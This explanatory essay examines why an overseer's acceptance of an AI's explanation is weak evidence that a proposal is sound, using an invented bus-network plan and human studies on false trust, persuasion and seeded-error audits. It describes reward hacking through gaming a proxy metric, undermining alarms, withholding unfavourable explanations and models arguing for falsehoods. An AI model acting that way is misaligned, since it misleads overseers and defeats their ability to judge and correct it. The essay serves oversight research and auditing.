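# Persuasive but wrong explanations: why following an AI's explanation is weak evidence of understanding, and which tests to add

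## Approving an AI's proposal because its explanation makes sense

People who supervise AI systems often have to approve answers and plans that they could not have produced themselves. They commonly read the AI's explanation and approve if it makes sense. The person who decides, alone or with help from other AI systems, is the *overseer*, and their approval is an *endorsement*, whether it puts a plan into use or serves as a reward in training. An endorsement is *explanation-based* if the overseer gives it because they followed the explanation and found it convincing. Its usefulness depends on how well it distinguishes *sound* proposals (correct answers, and plans that would work as claimed) from *unsound* ones.

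In an invented case, a city asks an AI system to redesign its bus network, which has about seventy routes and an average door-to-door trip of 38 minutes. The AI proposes to withdraw nine lightly used routes and move their buses to six trunk lines, so that buses on those lines come every six minutes instead of every twelve. Drivers would also wait briefly at four interchanges so that riders who change lines catch their connection. The forecast is an average trip of 34 minutes on the same budget. The overseer is the city's network planner, who would not have come up with this plan and has to approve or refuse it.

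The AI explains that riders who turn up without checking a timetable wait, on average, half the gap between buses. It says that halving the gap therefore cuts the average wait from six minutes to three, and that the timed connections save another minute, giving the forecast saving of four minutes. The planner knows the half-the-gap rule, checks the sum and has no objections.

The plan could still be unsound. The rule that the average wait is half the gap holds only when buses come at even intervals, and buses on busy lines tend to bunch. If the gaps alternate between one minute and eleven, the average gap is still six minutes, but eleven riders in twelve arrive during a long gap, and the average wait is about 5.1 minutes. The new service would then save riders just under a minute instead of three.

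The average trip time could also fall to the forecast 34 minutes without anyone travelling faster. Suppose that of every hundred trips, ninety take 34 minutes and ten take 74, which gives the present average of 38, and that the ten long trips depend on the nine withdrawn routes. If those ten riders stop taking the bus, the average over the remaining trips is 34 minutes.

### Why the overseer asks for an explanation

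*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives designing a transit system as one example of a task with no good training signal. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label an image. But for tasks "beyond human scale", no program can do the scoring, and no single person can take in enough of the situation to judge what the AI is doing. The true outcome may become clear in the very long run, but that feedback is slow.

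Developers therefore tend to train on a substitute that they can measure sooner. Christiano and colleagues give the example of using user-reported satisfaction in place of long-term benefit to society. An AI that maximizes reported satisfaction may make things look better than they are, or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Average trip time is a similar substitute. If cutting routes lowers the average by driving away the riders with the longest trips, training will reward that as readily as a real improvement, and an overseer who looks only at results will approve it.

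Training on results can also produce plans that are good for reasons the overseer does not see. A pattern of interchanges might work because of a regularity across millions of recorded trips that no planner has noticed. An overseer who rejected every plan they did not understand would avoid the ones that only look good, but would also lose these good ones. The overseer therefore asks for an explanation, which is supposed to help them tell the two apart.

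One line of research tries to make the overseer better at judging. Christiano and colleagues propose *iterated amplification*, in which a person breaks a question into subquestions, several copies of the current AI answer them, and the person combines the answers. The bus planner might ask one copy how evenly buses run on each trunk line and another who rides the nine routes. Developers then train the AI to give the team's answers directly and repeat the process with copies of the improved AI. Christiano requires that the overseer be able to anticipate an action's good consequences, not just observe that things seem to have turned out well.

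It is unclear how much this kind of help would benefit the planner. The 2018 experiments used five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and replaced the person with a hand-written algorithm. They therefore give no evidence on whether people can break real tasks into parts. Hubinger (2020) also notes that the approach depends on this ability, arguing in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that a system trained to imitate a team of people consulting one another will not solve hard problems if those problems need flashes of insight that the team cannot reproduce.

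### Informed oversight

The planner lacks what Christiano calls *informed oversight*. An overseer has it when they can work out everything the AI knows about how good a proposed action is. Being more intelligent than the AI does not guarantee it. For example, if developers reward an AI for original stories and it copies a passage from an obscure novel, even a very clever overseer will rate the story highly if they have not read the novel. Similarly, if the reward depends on a computer network appearing free of attacks, an AI can earn it by undermining the alarms.

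People can also fail to foresee the bad effects of their own ideas, but Christiano argues that when they make a sophisticated decision themselves, they normally understand why it should work, unless they were lucky or ran a very powerful search. Training is a very powerful search that repeatedly adjusts the system and keeps whatever scores well, so the reasons for a high score may be ones that no person has looked at.

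Christiano has two doubts about the obvious remedy, which is to ask the AI to explain itself. First, the overseer sometimes needs a hint about why an action is bad, and an AI trained to win approval has no incentive to give one. (This is a motive for *debate*, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers before a judge.) Second, some of what the AI knows comes from complicated regularities in its training data, and hints may not be enough to convey those to anyone.

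In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders considers a scheme to encourage candour by rewarding the AI for the overseer's rating of the action plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. This scheme can fail when a good explanation would lower the rating. With invented numbers for the bus plan, a vague account might earn a rating of 9 and an informativeness score of 1, while a full account that includes the lost riders earns 3 and 5. Training would then favour the vague account, which scores 10 in total against 8. Enough extra weight on informativeness would reverse this result, but whoever sets the weight must choose it without knowing what the AI might leave out.

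### Three grades of understanding

An overseer who says "I understand the plan" may mean several things. The philosopher Alison Hills, in "Understanding Why" (2016), lists the abilities that go with understanding why something is so. A person who understands can:

- follow an explanation that someone else gives;
- explain the matter in their own words;
- draw the conclusion from the reason for it;
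- draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason in a neighbouring case;
- supply the right reason, given only the conclusion;
- supply the right reason in a neighbouring case.

Following an explanation is one of six abilities, and the only one the planner has shown so far. For auditing approvals, these abilities fall into three grades.

*Following* an explanation means reading each line, seeing how it leads to the next and finding no gap. The reader has to recognize an argument, not produce one. The planner followed the half-the-gap argument, and would have followed it just as well in a city where every bus bunches. Some evidence suggests that what an AI displays beside its answer can weaken a human check. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI assistant for checking the facts in AI outputs. People relied on the assistant too much when they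 saw its explanation, confidence and label, but their trust was more appropriate when they saw only search results and evidence. Fact-checking is an easier case, though, because a document often settles the question, whereas the planner cannot look up next year's bus trips.

*Rebuilding* means setting the explanation aside and trying to reach its conclusion from the underlying material, here the route maps, arrival records and passenger counts. It uses the abilities Hills describes to get from reason to conclusion and back. Explaining an argument in one's own words is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks, because a reader with a good memory can paraphrase an argument they could never have put together. The starting point also matters, because a planner working from the arrival records would notice the uneven gaps almost at once, while one working from the textbook rule would repeat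 the AI's mistake and feel surer of it.

*Predicting* means forecasting cases that the explanation did not cover, which Hills calls neighbouring cases. Examples are what happens to waits on a trunk line where roadworks delay every third bus, or what happens if the city keeps three of the nine routes. Another philosopher, Stephen Grimm, holds that grasping a cause consists in being able to anticipate how a change in one part of a system will, or will not, change another part. A planner who had only followed the explanation would answer "three minutes" for any line with an average gap of six minutes, and arrival data from a line that already runs that often would show that the answer is wrong.

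The three grades are not strictly ordered. A veteran dispatcher may forecast bunching very well but be unable to explain why it happens, and a student may derive the formula for waiting times but misjudge the waits on real streets. But following an explanation is the least demanding of the three, and an overseer can do it without being able to do either of the others.

A person can accept an expert's explanations and still be unable to handle a new case. Grimm and Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij describe an apprentice fire investigator who has asked an expert every question she can think of and is willing to believe all the answers, but still cannot interpret a complex new fire scene on her own. Some philosophers hold that she lacks an ability over and above belief, and others that she has not really taken in everything the expert believes. Many have concluded that understanding is a kind of know-how.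 Sullivan, in *Understanding*, disagrees and argues that the abilities in question are the same kind that people use in ordinary knowledge of facts. An overseer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the apprentice fails at the new scene on any of these views, and an auditor can always test for that failure by presenting a new scene.

### Two ways for an explanation to be wrong

When an AI explains its own proposal, it normally claims both that the plan will work for the reasons given and that it chose the plan for those reasons. Either claim can be false while the other is true.

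An explanation with a false premise or an invalid step is wrong about the world, even if every number in it is correct. "Riders wait half the gap between buses" is a false premise in a city where buses bunch. Going from "the average recorded trip gets shorter" to "riders travel faster" is an invalid step, because the average also falls if the riders with the longest trips stop travelling.

An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly reports what caused the AI to give its answer, whether or not the answer is right. An *unfaithful* explanation is wrong about the AI. The planner may have a *chain of thought* (also called a reasoning trace), which is the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer, or a *post-hoc explanation*, which it writes afterwards to justify the answer, or both. Either kind can be faithful or unfaithful, because a model can name the real cause after it answers,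 or write steps beforehand that have little to do with its answer.

The bus plan can illustrate all four combinations:

| | Faithful: reports why the AI chose the plan | Unfaithful: misreports why the AI chose the plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Right about the world** | Buses keep to six-minute gaps and waits fall by half. The AI chose the plan for that reason. | Waits do fall by half. But the AI chose the plan because withdrawing the nine routes takes the longest trips out of the average. |
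| **Wrong about the world** | The AI chose the plan because it reckoned each wait as half the gap. Buses bunch, and waits barely fall. | Buses bunch, and waits barely fall. The AI chose the plan because the longest trips drop out of the average. |

The two faults need different tests. Faithfulness checks test the AI's reasons. For example, the explanation never mentions riders who give up, so the planner might change the formula to count them against the plan and see whether the AI still proposes to withdraw the same routes. This check can show that the stated reasons were not the real ones, but it cannot show whether buses will bunch. To test that, the planner could rebuild the argument from the records, hear the best case against the plan, or check the claim directly by running one trunk line at six-minute gaps for a month. Prediction tests can serve either purpose, depending on whether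 the planner predicts what riders will experience or what the AI will propose next.

Which fault matters more depends on what the endorsement is for. If the city wants one plan and will never use the system again, the faults about the world matter most, and the planner can accept the upper right cell if so few riders are lost that the plan still does what the city wants. If the endorsement also serves as a training reward, that cell is dangerous. The reward strengthens whatever led the AI to the plan. Here, the AI was led to it because it removed long trips from the average, so the next plan may withdraw twenty routes and add no buses.

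## Measuring what an accepted explanation is worth

The bus planner followed the AI's explanation and found nothing wrong with it. How much this should raise anyone's confidence in the plan depends on how often the planner would accept a bad plan with an equally readable explanation. An auditor can't tell this from a single decision, but can estimate it by having overseers judge many proposals whose soundness the auditor already knows.

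### The procedure

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran a test of this kind on exam problems. Its steps carry over to most approvals:

1. Collect items with known answers, half of them wrong. Palod and colleagues took mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam of the Indian Institutes of Technology, which have an answer key. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, had attempted them, so the wrong answers were a model's own mistakes. For plans, an auditor could use old projects whose results are on record.
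2. Choose overseers who can follow the subject but cannot solve the items. People who can solve a problem will check the answer themselves and don't need the explanation, while people with no background find every explanation equally opaque. Palod and colleagues recruited high-school graduates online and asked them before each problem whether they could solve it.
3. Show the items with and without explanations, to different people. Each participant saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, in one of five conditions. Four of the problems were the same for everybody, so the difficulty of those four could not account for differences between the groups.
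4. Record whether each person accepts each answer, and give them a stake in being right. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgment.
5. Count the acceptances separately for right and wrong answers.

The even split in step 1 matters because careless overseers are hard to detect when the AI is usually right. If 98% of its answers are right, someone who accepts everything will be right 98% of the time. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) also notes that people who go along with an accurate system can score well without telling good advice from bad.

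A common variant asks people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) uses this design to examine what people do when the two answers conflict. The design does not suit an overseer like the bus planner, who had no plan of their own to compare with the AI's.

### Four rates

The counts give four numbers:

- acceptance rate for sound items = sound items accepted ÷ all sound items
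- false acceptance rate = unsound items accepted ÷ all unsound items
- false trust = unsound items accepted ÷ all items accepted
- likelihood ratio = acceptance rate for sound items ÷ false acceptance rate

In one of Palod's groups, 25 people saw each answer together with the model's reasoning trace. They accepted 75 of 100 right answers and 54 of 100 wrong ones, so their acceptance rate for sound items was 75% and their false acceptance rate was 54%. Of the 129 answers they accepted, 54 were wrong, so false trust was 41.9%. The likelihood ratio was 75/54, or about 1.4.

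False trust tells an overseer how much of what they approved is bad, but it depends on how many bad proposals they received. If only one answer in ten had been wrong and people had behaved in the same way, false trust would have been about 7%. The likelihood ratio does not have this problem. Suppose that a share *b* of all proposals is sound, and that the overseer accepts a share *a* of the sound ones and *f* of the unsound ones. Accepted sound proposals then stand to accepted unsound ones as *b* × *a* to (1 − *b*) × *f*. This can be written as:

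odds that an accepted proposal is sound = *b*/(1 − *b*) × *a*/*f*

The first factor is the odds before anyone looked at the proposal, and the second is the likelihood ratio. Doctors use the same rule to interpret test results. *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* gives the rough scale they use for the ratio. A ratio above 10 is often conclusive, one between 2 and 5 slightly increases the likelihood of disease, and one between 1 and 2 increases it minimally.

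An auditor needs the acceptance rates for both right and wrong advice, because an interface can change how often people accept advice without changing how well they choose what to accept. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues on statistical grounds for separating the two. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed 67.8% of right advice and 56.2% of wrong advice with one interface, and 77.4% and 64.6% with another. The likelihood ratio is 1.2 with both.

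### What the exam experiment found

One group saw the reasoning trace, another saw the answer alone, and a third saw a short summary of the trace. A fourth group saw a *one-sided explanation*, in which a different model argued that the answer was right. The fifth saw a *two-sided explanation*, in which that model gave reasons the answer might be right and reasons it might be wrong. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the acceptance rates.

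| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio (95% interval) | Chance that an accepted answer is right, if 50% of all answers are | The same, if 90% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.1 (0.9–1.4) | 53% | 91% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.4 (1.1–1.7) | 58% | 93% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.3 (1.0–1.6) | 56% | 92% |
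| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.3 (1.0–1.6) | 56% | 92% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.4 (1.1–1.9) | 59% | 93% |

Acceptance was weak evidence in every group. With the reasoning trace, acceptance raised the chance that an answer was right from 50% to 58%, or from 90% to 93%. Refusal was not much stronger evidence. If 90% of answers were right and people behaved as they did here, about five in six of the answers they refused would be right.

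Palod and colleagues call reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuasive but not informative, and conclude that only the two-sided explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong, but their figures do not support this. People who saw the summary also accepted more right answers than those who saw the answer alone (66.0% against 60.4%) and fewer wrong ones (51.0% against 54.2%). People who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers and about the same share of wrong ones. False trust was lower with all four kinds of explanation (between 40.9% and 43.9%) than with the answer alone (47.3%), although Palod and colleagues write that only the two-sided explanation brought it below that level.

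People could tell right answers from wrong ones about equally well with the trace and the two-sided explanation. They accepted right answers more often than wrong ones by 21.0 percentage points with the trace and 20.8 with the two-sided explanation. But those who read arguments on both sides accepted fewer answers overall, both right and wrong. That may still be a reason to use two-sided explanations where approving a bad plan does much more harm than rejecting a good one.

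The samples are too small to rank the explanations. The study planned for 25 people per condition, though the published percentages imply 24 in two of the groups. In a regression that allowed for differences between people and between problems, people who saw the two-sided explanation were more accurate than those who saw only the answer (p = .032) and made fewer false acceptances than those who saw the one-sided explanation (p = .017). The two-sided explanation did not differ significantly from the trace or the summary on either measure. When Palod and colleagues compared the raw percentages without the regression, the intervals for the two significant differences included zero.

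The people most like the planner are those who said they could not solve the problem. In this subgroup, the trace did slightly better than the two-sided explanation. People who saw the trace judged 58.9% of answers correctly, with 43.9% false trust, against 56.7% and 45.9% for those who saw the two-sided explanation. With the answer alone, accuracy was 46.7%, slightly below chance. These differences are also too small to rely on.

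The two-sided explanations may not have been a strong version of the idea. Palod and colleagues print one, about an integral that the AI had evaluated correctly. Its case against the answer mostly lists mistakes someone might make, such as mishandling a substitution or forgetting a factor of one half, without identifying any particular line as doubtful. Such objections apply to almost any solution, so they could make readers more cautious without helping them find an error.

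Overall, acceptance is still weak evidence, since all five intervals end below 2. Accounting for the eight judgments each person made would widen the intervals somewhat, but a ratio of 5 or 10 is very unlikely for readers and problems like these. Professional overseers may do better in their own field, and newer models may make mistakes that are harder to see.

### Ratings of helpfulness

An auditor can't replace these measurements by asking overseers which explanations helped them. After each judgment, Palod's participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the reasoning traces. The one-sided explanations were rated highest but also had the highest false acceptance rate. A different model wrote them and was given only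 the problem and the answer, so it could not have reported how the first model reached that answer.

The published percentages also let us compare how often people accepted right and wrong answers, depending on whether they found the explanation helpful. People who found a reasoning trace helpful accepted 55 of 62 right answers and 43 of 51 wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.05, so their acceptance was almost no evidence that an answer was right. Those who did not find the trace helpful accepted 20 of 38 right answers and 11 of 49 wrong ones, a ratio of 2.3. With two-sided explanations the pattern reversed, with a ratio of 1.6 for people who found them helpful and 1.0 for the rest. Since people rated the explanation after judging the answer, some may have rated a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion. Either way, a high rating does not identify the explanations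 that expose errors.

### Seeding errors into live review

An auditor can measure how well a city's own planners catch errors by *seeding*, which means slipping proposals with known errors into their ordinary work and counting how many get through. The city can't learn this from results for volunteers and exam problems.

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose that each company building the most capable AI report the share of deliberately flawed AI proposals that its staff override. The researchers' organization, Apollo Research, has already planted failures in records of AI agents' work to test the automated monitors of Anthropic and OpenAI, but they know of no published test of the human reviewers who come after the monitors. A reviewer who overrides everything would get a perfect score on the proposed measure, so an auditor should also insert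 proposals known to be sound and count how many the reviewer accepts.

One detailed model comes from medicine. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital. They gave each case an invented name and number and kept it out of official reports. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file an abnormal finding. The researchers spread the cases over nine months, so the share of cancers in the workload rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. No radiologist reported recognizing a planted case.

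For AI proposals, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Take a proposal that somebody has verified independently, keep the original, and introduce one known error into a copy. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) recommends this for testing AI judgment in science, because the auditor then knows exactly where the fault lies.
2. Have the AI write an explanation for the altered proposal in its usual style, and check that the explanation does not give the error away.
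3. Send the proposal through the normal channel. When the Houston Forensic Science Center began planting test cases among its real ones, staff first studied how each section received its evidence so that the fakes would look the same, as Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) describe in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*.
4. Record the decision, then withdraw the proposal before anyone acts on it. If approvals also serve as training rewards, remove this one from the training data.

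Secrecy matters because people who know they are being tested may work differently. *Blind testing in firearms* gives this as one reason that tests forensic examiners know about may overstate the examiners' accuracy. Pistillo and colleagues expect seeded tests of AI oversight to overstate detection for the same reason if reviewers suspect a test.

Rare errors are also easier to miss than common ones. Evans and colleagues later showed the same 100 mammograms, half of them from cancer cases, to six of the radiologists in a laboratory session. The radiologists missed 12% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 27% of the healthy cases, compared with 30% and 20% in the clinic. If passing a mammogram as clear counts as an acceptance, its likelihood ratio was 73/12, or about 6, in the laboratory and 80/30, or about 2.7, in the clinic. The two settings differed in more than how common cancer was, but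 *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that Wolfe and colleagues found a similar effect when they varied only how often a target appeared. People missed 7% of targets that appeared half of the time, 16% of those that appeared a tenth of the time and 30% of those that appeared once in a hundred.

A test with half of its items wrong is therefore efficient, but it probably overstates how well people reject wrong answers. The last column of the table above assumes that people would behave the same way if only one answer in ten were wrong, but they might well accept more of the wrong ones.

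### How many errors to seed

The number depends on how precise the estimate has to be. If the auditor expects a false acceptance rate *p* and wants to know it to within *w* either way, with 95% confidence, the usual formula is:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *w*²

Estimating a rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 seeded errors. A margin of 5 points takes four times as many. Rates further from 50% need fewer. *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria* gives 264 as the number of known cases needed for an interval 10 points wide when a test should detect 80% of cases.

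A small trial can overstate or understate how often overseers accept errors. If they accept ten of twenty seeded errors, their true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 72%. Even if they catch all of thirty, they may still be accepting nearly one error in ten. Estimating a likelihood ratio takes even more data, because both acceptance rates are uncertain. An auditor would need about 500 sound and 500 unsound proposals to estimate a ratio like the 1.4 for reasoning traces to within about 10%.

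These numbers are manageable for an office but usually not for one person. If ten overseers each decide on twenty proposals a week, four seeded errors a week across the office would make up only 2% of their work and total 96 in about six months. That would give a usable rate for the office, but each overseer would have seen only nine or ten of the errors, too few to tell who is careful.

### Which errors to seed

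A large sample doesn't help if the planted errors are unlike the real ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that overseers accept 10% of proposals with an arithmetic error and 70% of those that leave out something important. An auditor who plants four arithmetic errors for every omission will measure a false acceptance rate of 22%. If the AI actually makes four omissions for every arithmetic error, the true rate is 58%. If overseers also accept 75% of sound proposals, the auditor will calculate a likelihood ratio of 3.4, when the true ratio is 1.3.

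The difference between slips and omissions is plausible. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that when errors were planted in AI reasoning, readers detected few of the omissions. The explanation of the bus plan has an omission too, because it never mentions the riders who may stop taking the bus. Arithmetic slips are easier to plant and score, so an auditor in a hurry will tend to plant too many of them.

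Planted errors can also be too obvious. Airports project images of guns and bombs onto X-rays of real luggage to test security staff. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 such images from one airport, where staff normally spotted 88% of the items. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic because the item sat at an odd angle or was somewhere no attacker would leave it, such as a gun on top of a purse. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the 88% probably overstates how many real threats the staff would find, though the scores are still useful for comparing screeners. Clear-cut cases have a similar effect in medical research. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a review of 184 studies, which found that those recruiting patients and healthy people separately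 tended to overstate a test's performance threefold.

To keep the mix of planted errors realistic, the auditor can record errors found after a proposal passed review and plant more of the same kinds. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies keep such a log for AI-generated research work, recording the type of defect, the kind of human review it went through and how long it took to surface. Such a log contains only errors that somebody eventually noticed. If the nine withdrawn bus routes lose their riders and the average trip still falls to 34 minutes, the city may never enter the plan in its log.

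## How often people accept explanations of false claims

In the exam experiment, people accepted about half of the wrong answers, whichever explanation they saw. In other tasks the share has ranged from about a fifth to more than nine in ten. It depends a good deal on how much people already know about the question and whether they can check the answer against anything. The experiments also differ in why the explanation is wrong. In some, researchers told an AI to argue for a falsehood. In others, the AI made a mistake without being told to mislead, which is the situation overseers face more often.

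### AIs told to argue for falsehoods

In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 people in the United States to rate 20 statements each, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). About half the people rated news headlines and the rest rated trivia. After each rating, an AI system told them that the statement was true or false, and they could revise their rating. Half of these verdicts were wrong. Some people saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, a language model from 2020. To get deceptive explanations, the researchers had GPT-3 complete the words "This is TRUE because" for false statements and "This is FALSE because" for true ones.

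A wrong verdict with no explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. Most of the total effect therefore came from the verdict, and the explanation increased the verdict's effect by a little under half.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not planned this comparison. They measured how far a rating moved in either direction, and people who already lean the right way have less room to move towards the truth. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can go up by one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one. The result therefore does not show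 that a false explanation is more convincing than a true one when ratings have equal room to move in either direction.

The trivia half of the study deserves less weight because one printed example is mislabeled. The study marks "The black box in a plane is black" as true, so it counts the correct explanation, that the box is bright orange, as deceptive.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared how well people and an AI persuade others of right and wrong answers. In the study, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and future events. Some took it alone, and the rest chatted about each question with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.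 Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for.

Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% when it was wrong. With human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%. Claude's rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for right answers and 10.3 points higher for wrong ones, so agreeing with Claude was weaker evidence of being right than agreeing with a person (a likelihood ratio of 1.9 against 2.4). Some quiz takers would have picked the same answer without any chat, so these figures don't measure persuasion alone. Claude's influence declined during the quiz, while the human persuaders' influence did not.

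*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions that people found much harder. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and got 49% right, no better than guessing. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025, in separate text chats. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four chats it was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student's group, and students learned the correct answer after each chat. The fifth chat was about a question the student had felt unsure about. In that chat the model always disagreed with the student, and it was right about half the time.

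In the fifth chat, 79% of students switched to the model's answer, 82% when it was wrong and 76% when it was right. The difference is not statistically significant, but there was no sign that true answers were easier to argue for. When the model had been right in all four earlier chats and then argued for a false answer, 23 of 24 students (96%) accepted it. With so few students, the true rate could be anywhere from about 79% to nearly 100%. The chats took just over a minute on average. Across all groups, students' confidence in their answer to the last question rose from 21% to 76%, while the share who had it right went from 51% to 47%.

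People did better on questions where they were sure of their answer. In a later experiment, when students had no feedback and chatted about such questions, they came to agree with the model 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. The difference between these rates was not consistent across experiments. In the first chat, before the model had a track record, the rates were 84% and 57% in the first two experiments combined, but 65% and 59% in the third. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5 and 140 online volunteers replaced the students, people accepted 78% of true answers and 63% of false ones, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

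Being confident in a correct answer only partly protected students from being persuaded of a wrong one. The third experiment, with 420 students, ended with a question that each student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. The model always argued for the wrong answer, and 42% of the students who chatted with it accepted that answer. Other students saw only a one-line message stating that the wrong answer was correct, and 17% of them accepted it, so the chat was more than twice as effective as the same false claim without any argument.

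Human persuaders in the experiment with GPT-5 were much less successful with false answers, succeeding 33% of the time. Their success rate was lowest, at 26%, when they had chosen the correct answer themselves but had to argue for a false one, and it rose to 43% when they had made the same mistake they were defending. Listeners can apparently detect something when a person argues for an answer they don't believe, and an overseer may be used to relying on that.

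### What feedback changes

Jones and colleagues also tested whether people learn to distrust an assistant that keeps misleading them. In the first experiment, students learned to do this somewhat. In the last chat, 95% accepted the model's answer if it had been right four times in a row, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had been wrong four times in a row.

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 other students, who were never told the correct answers. Acceptance in the last chat was 90%, 88% and 89%, so the model's record made no difference. In the third experiment, students were randomly assigned to receive feedback or no feedback, and the results confirmed this finding. With feedback, students in the chat groups accepted a false answer 67% of the time if the model had been reliable and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures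 were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Students without feedback had some sense of when the assistant was wrong. In the second experiment, they rated how often it had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7, giving an average of 4.0 to an assistant that was always wrong and 3.0 to one that was always right. They still followed both to the same extent. Students who got feedback clearly recognized a bad assistant but didn't know why it was bad. They thought it about equally likely that the assistant had made mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had told it to mislead them (5.9).

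A long history of approvals is therefore of little use to an overseer if nobody checks how the plans turned out. A planner who has approved twenty of the AI's plans without seeing the results is in the same position as the students in the second experiment. Trust in the AI advisers also tended to start high. In the first chat with GPT-5, people accepted 83% of the answers that contradicted their own, so feedback could lower trust further than it could raise it.

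However, these experiments made the lesson easy to learn, because people readily notice when an assistant is wrong four times out of four. Most AI systems in use are wrong only occasionally. People can learn from feedback roughly how often such a system is right, but not whether the answer in front of them is wrong.

### Explanations of honest mistakes

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si et al., 2024), people checked factual claims using either ChatGPT's explanations or search results. The two groups were about equally accurate. The group with explanations was faster but relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Showing people arguments on both sides reduced this overreliance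 but did not make them significantly more accurate than people using search.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied how persuasive an AI's explanations were meant to be. Their 320 participants used a table of facts, such as age and education, to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, made predictions from the same facts and was right about 70% of the time. Some participants saw only its prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. All participants learned the correct answer after every decision.

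People followed the AI significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. Persuasive explanations had a similar but less certain effect, and extreme ones did not raise acceptance significantly, perhaps because they put people off. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

Following a fairly good AI more often should raise accuracy a little, even if people choose blindly when to follow it. If the AI is right 70% of the time and people accept five more predictions in every hundred at random, on average 3.5 of the five will be right and 1.5 wrong, a net gain of two correct decisions. A gain that small could go unnoticed in an experiment of this size. In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues looked at right and wrong predictions separately and found that acceptance of wrong ones had risen as much as acceptance of right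 ones, and in some groups more. If the result holds up, explanations of wrong predictions misled people even though they got feedback after every decision.

*Critical or Compliant?* tests whether people notice mistakes in the reasoning itself. Its 800 participants each read one AI explanation of a moral judgment about a picture and a short scenario. The researchers had altered most of the explanations by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inserting an invented detail. They asked each reader whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Readers said yes for 39% of explanations with a missing step, 69% of those with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail. They also said yes for 15.5% of the unaltered explanations.

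Readers who missed an error agreed with the AI's judgment almost as much as those who had read a sound explanation (4.1 against 4.2 on a seven-point scale), while those who reported an error agreed less (3.3). Readers reported an error in 50% of explanations with cautious phrases such as "it seems", but in 41% of those with confident phrases such as "without doubt". These figures appear to include the sound explanations, so part of the difference may be that readers reported fewer errors where there were none.

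The study is a limited guide to how overseers would perform. Moral judgments have no answer key, and some readers may have thought a missing step too obvious to need stating. Asking people directly about errors probably also made them more alert than they would be in ordinary work. Still, missing steps were the hardest error to detect, and they were also the most common error the researchers found in explanations from six AI models.

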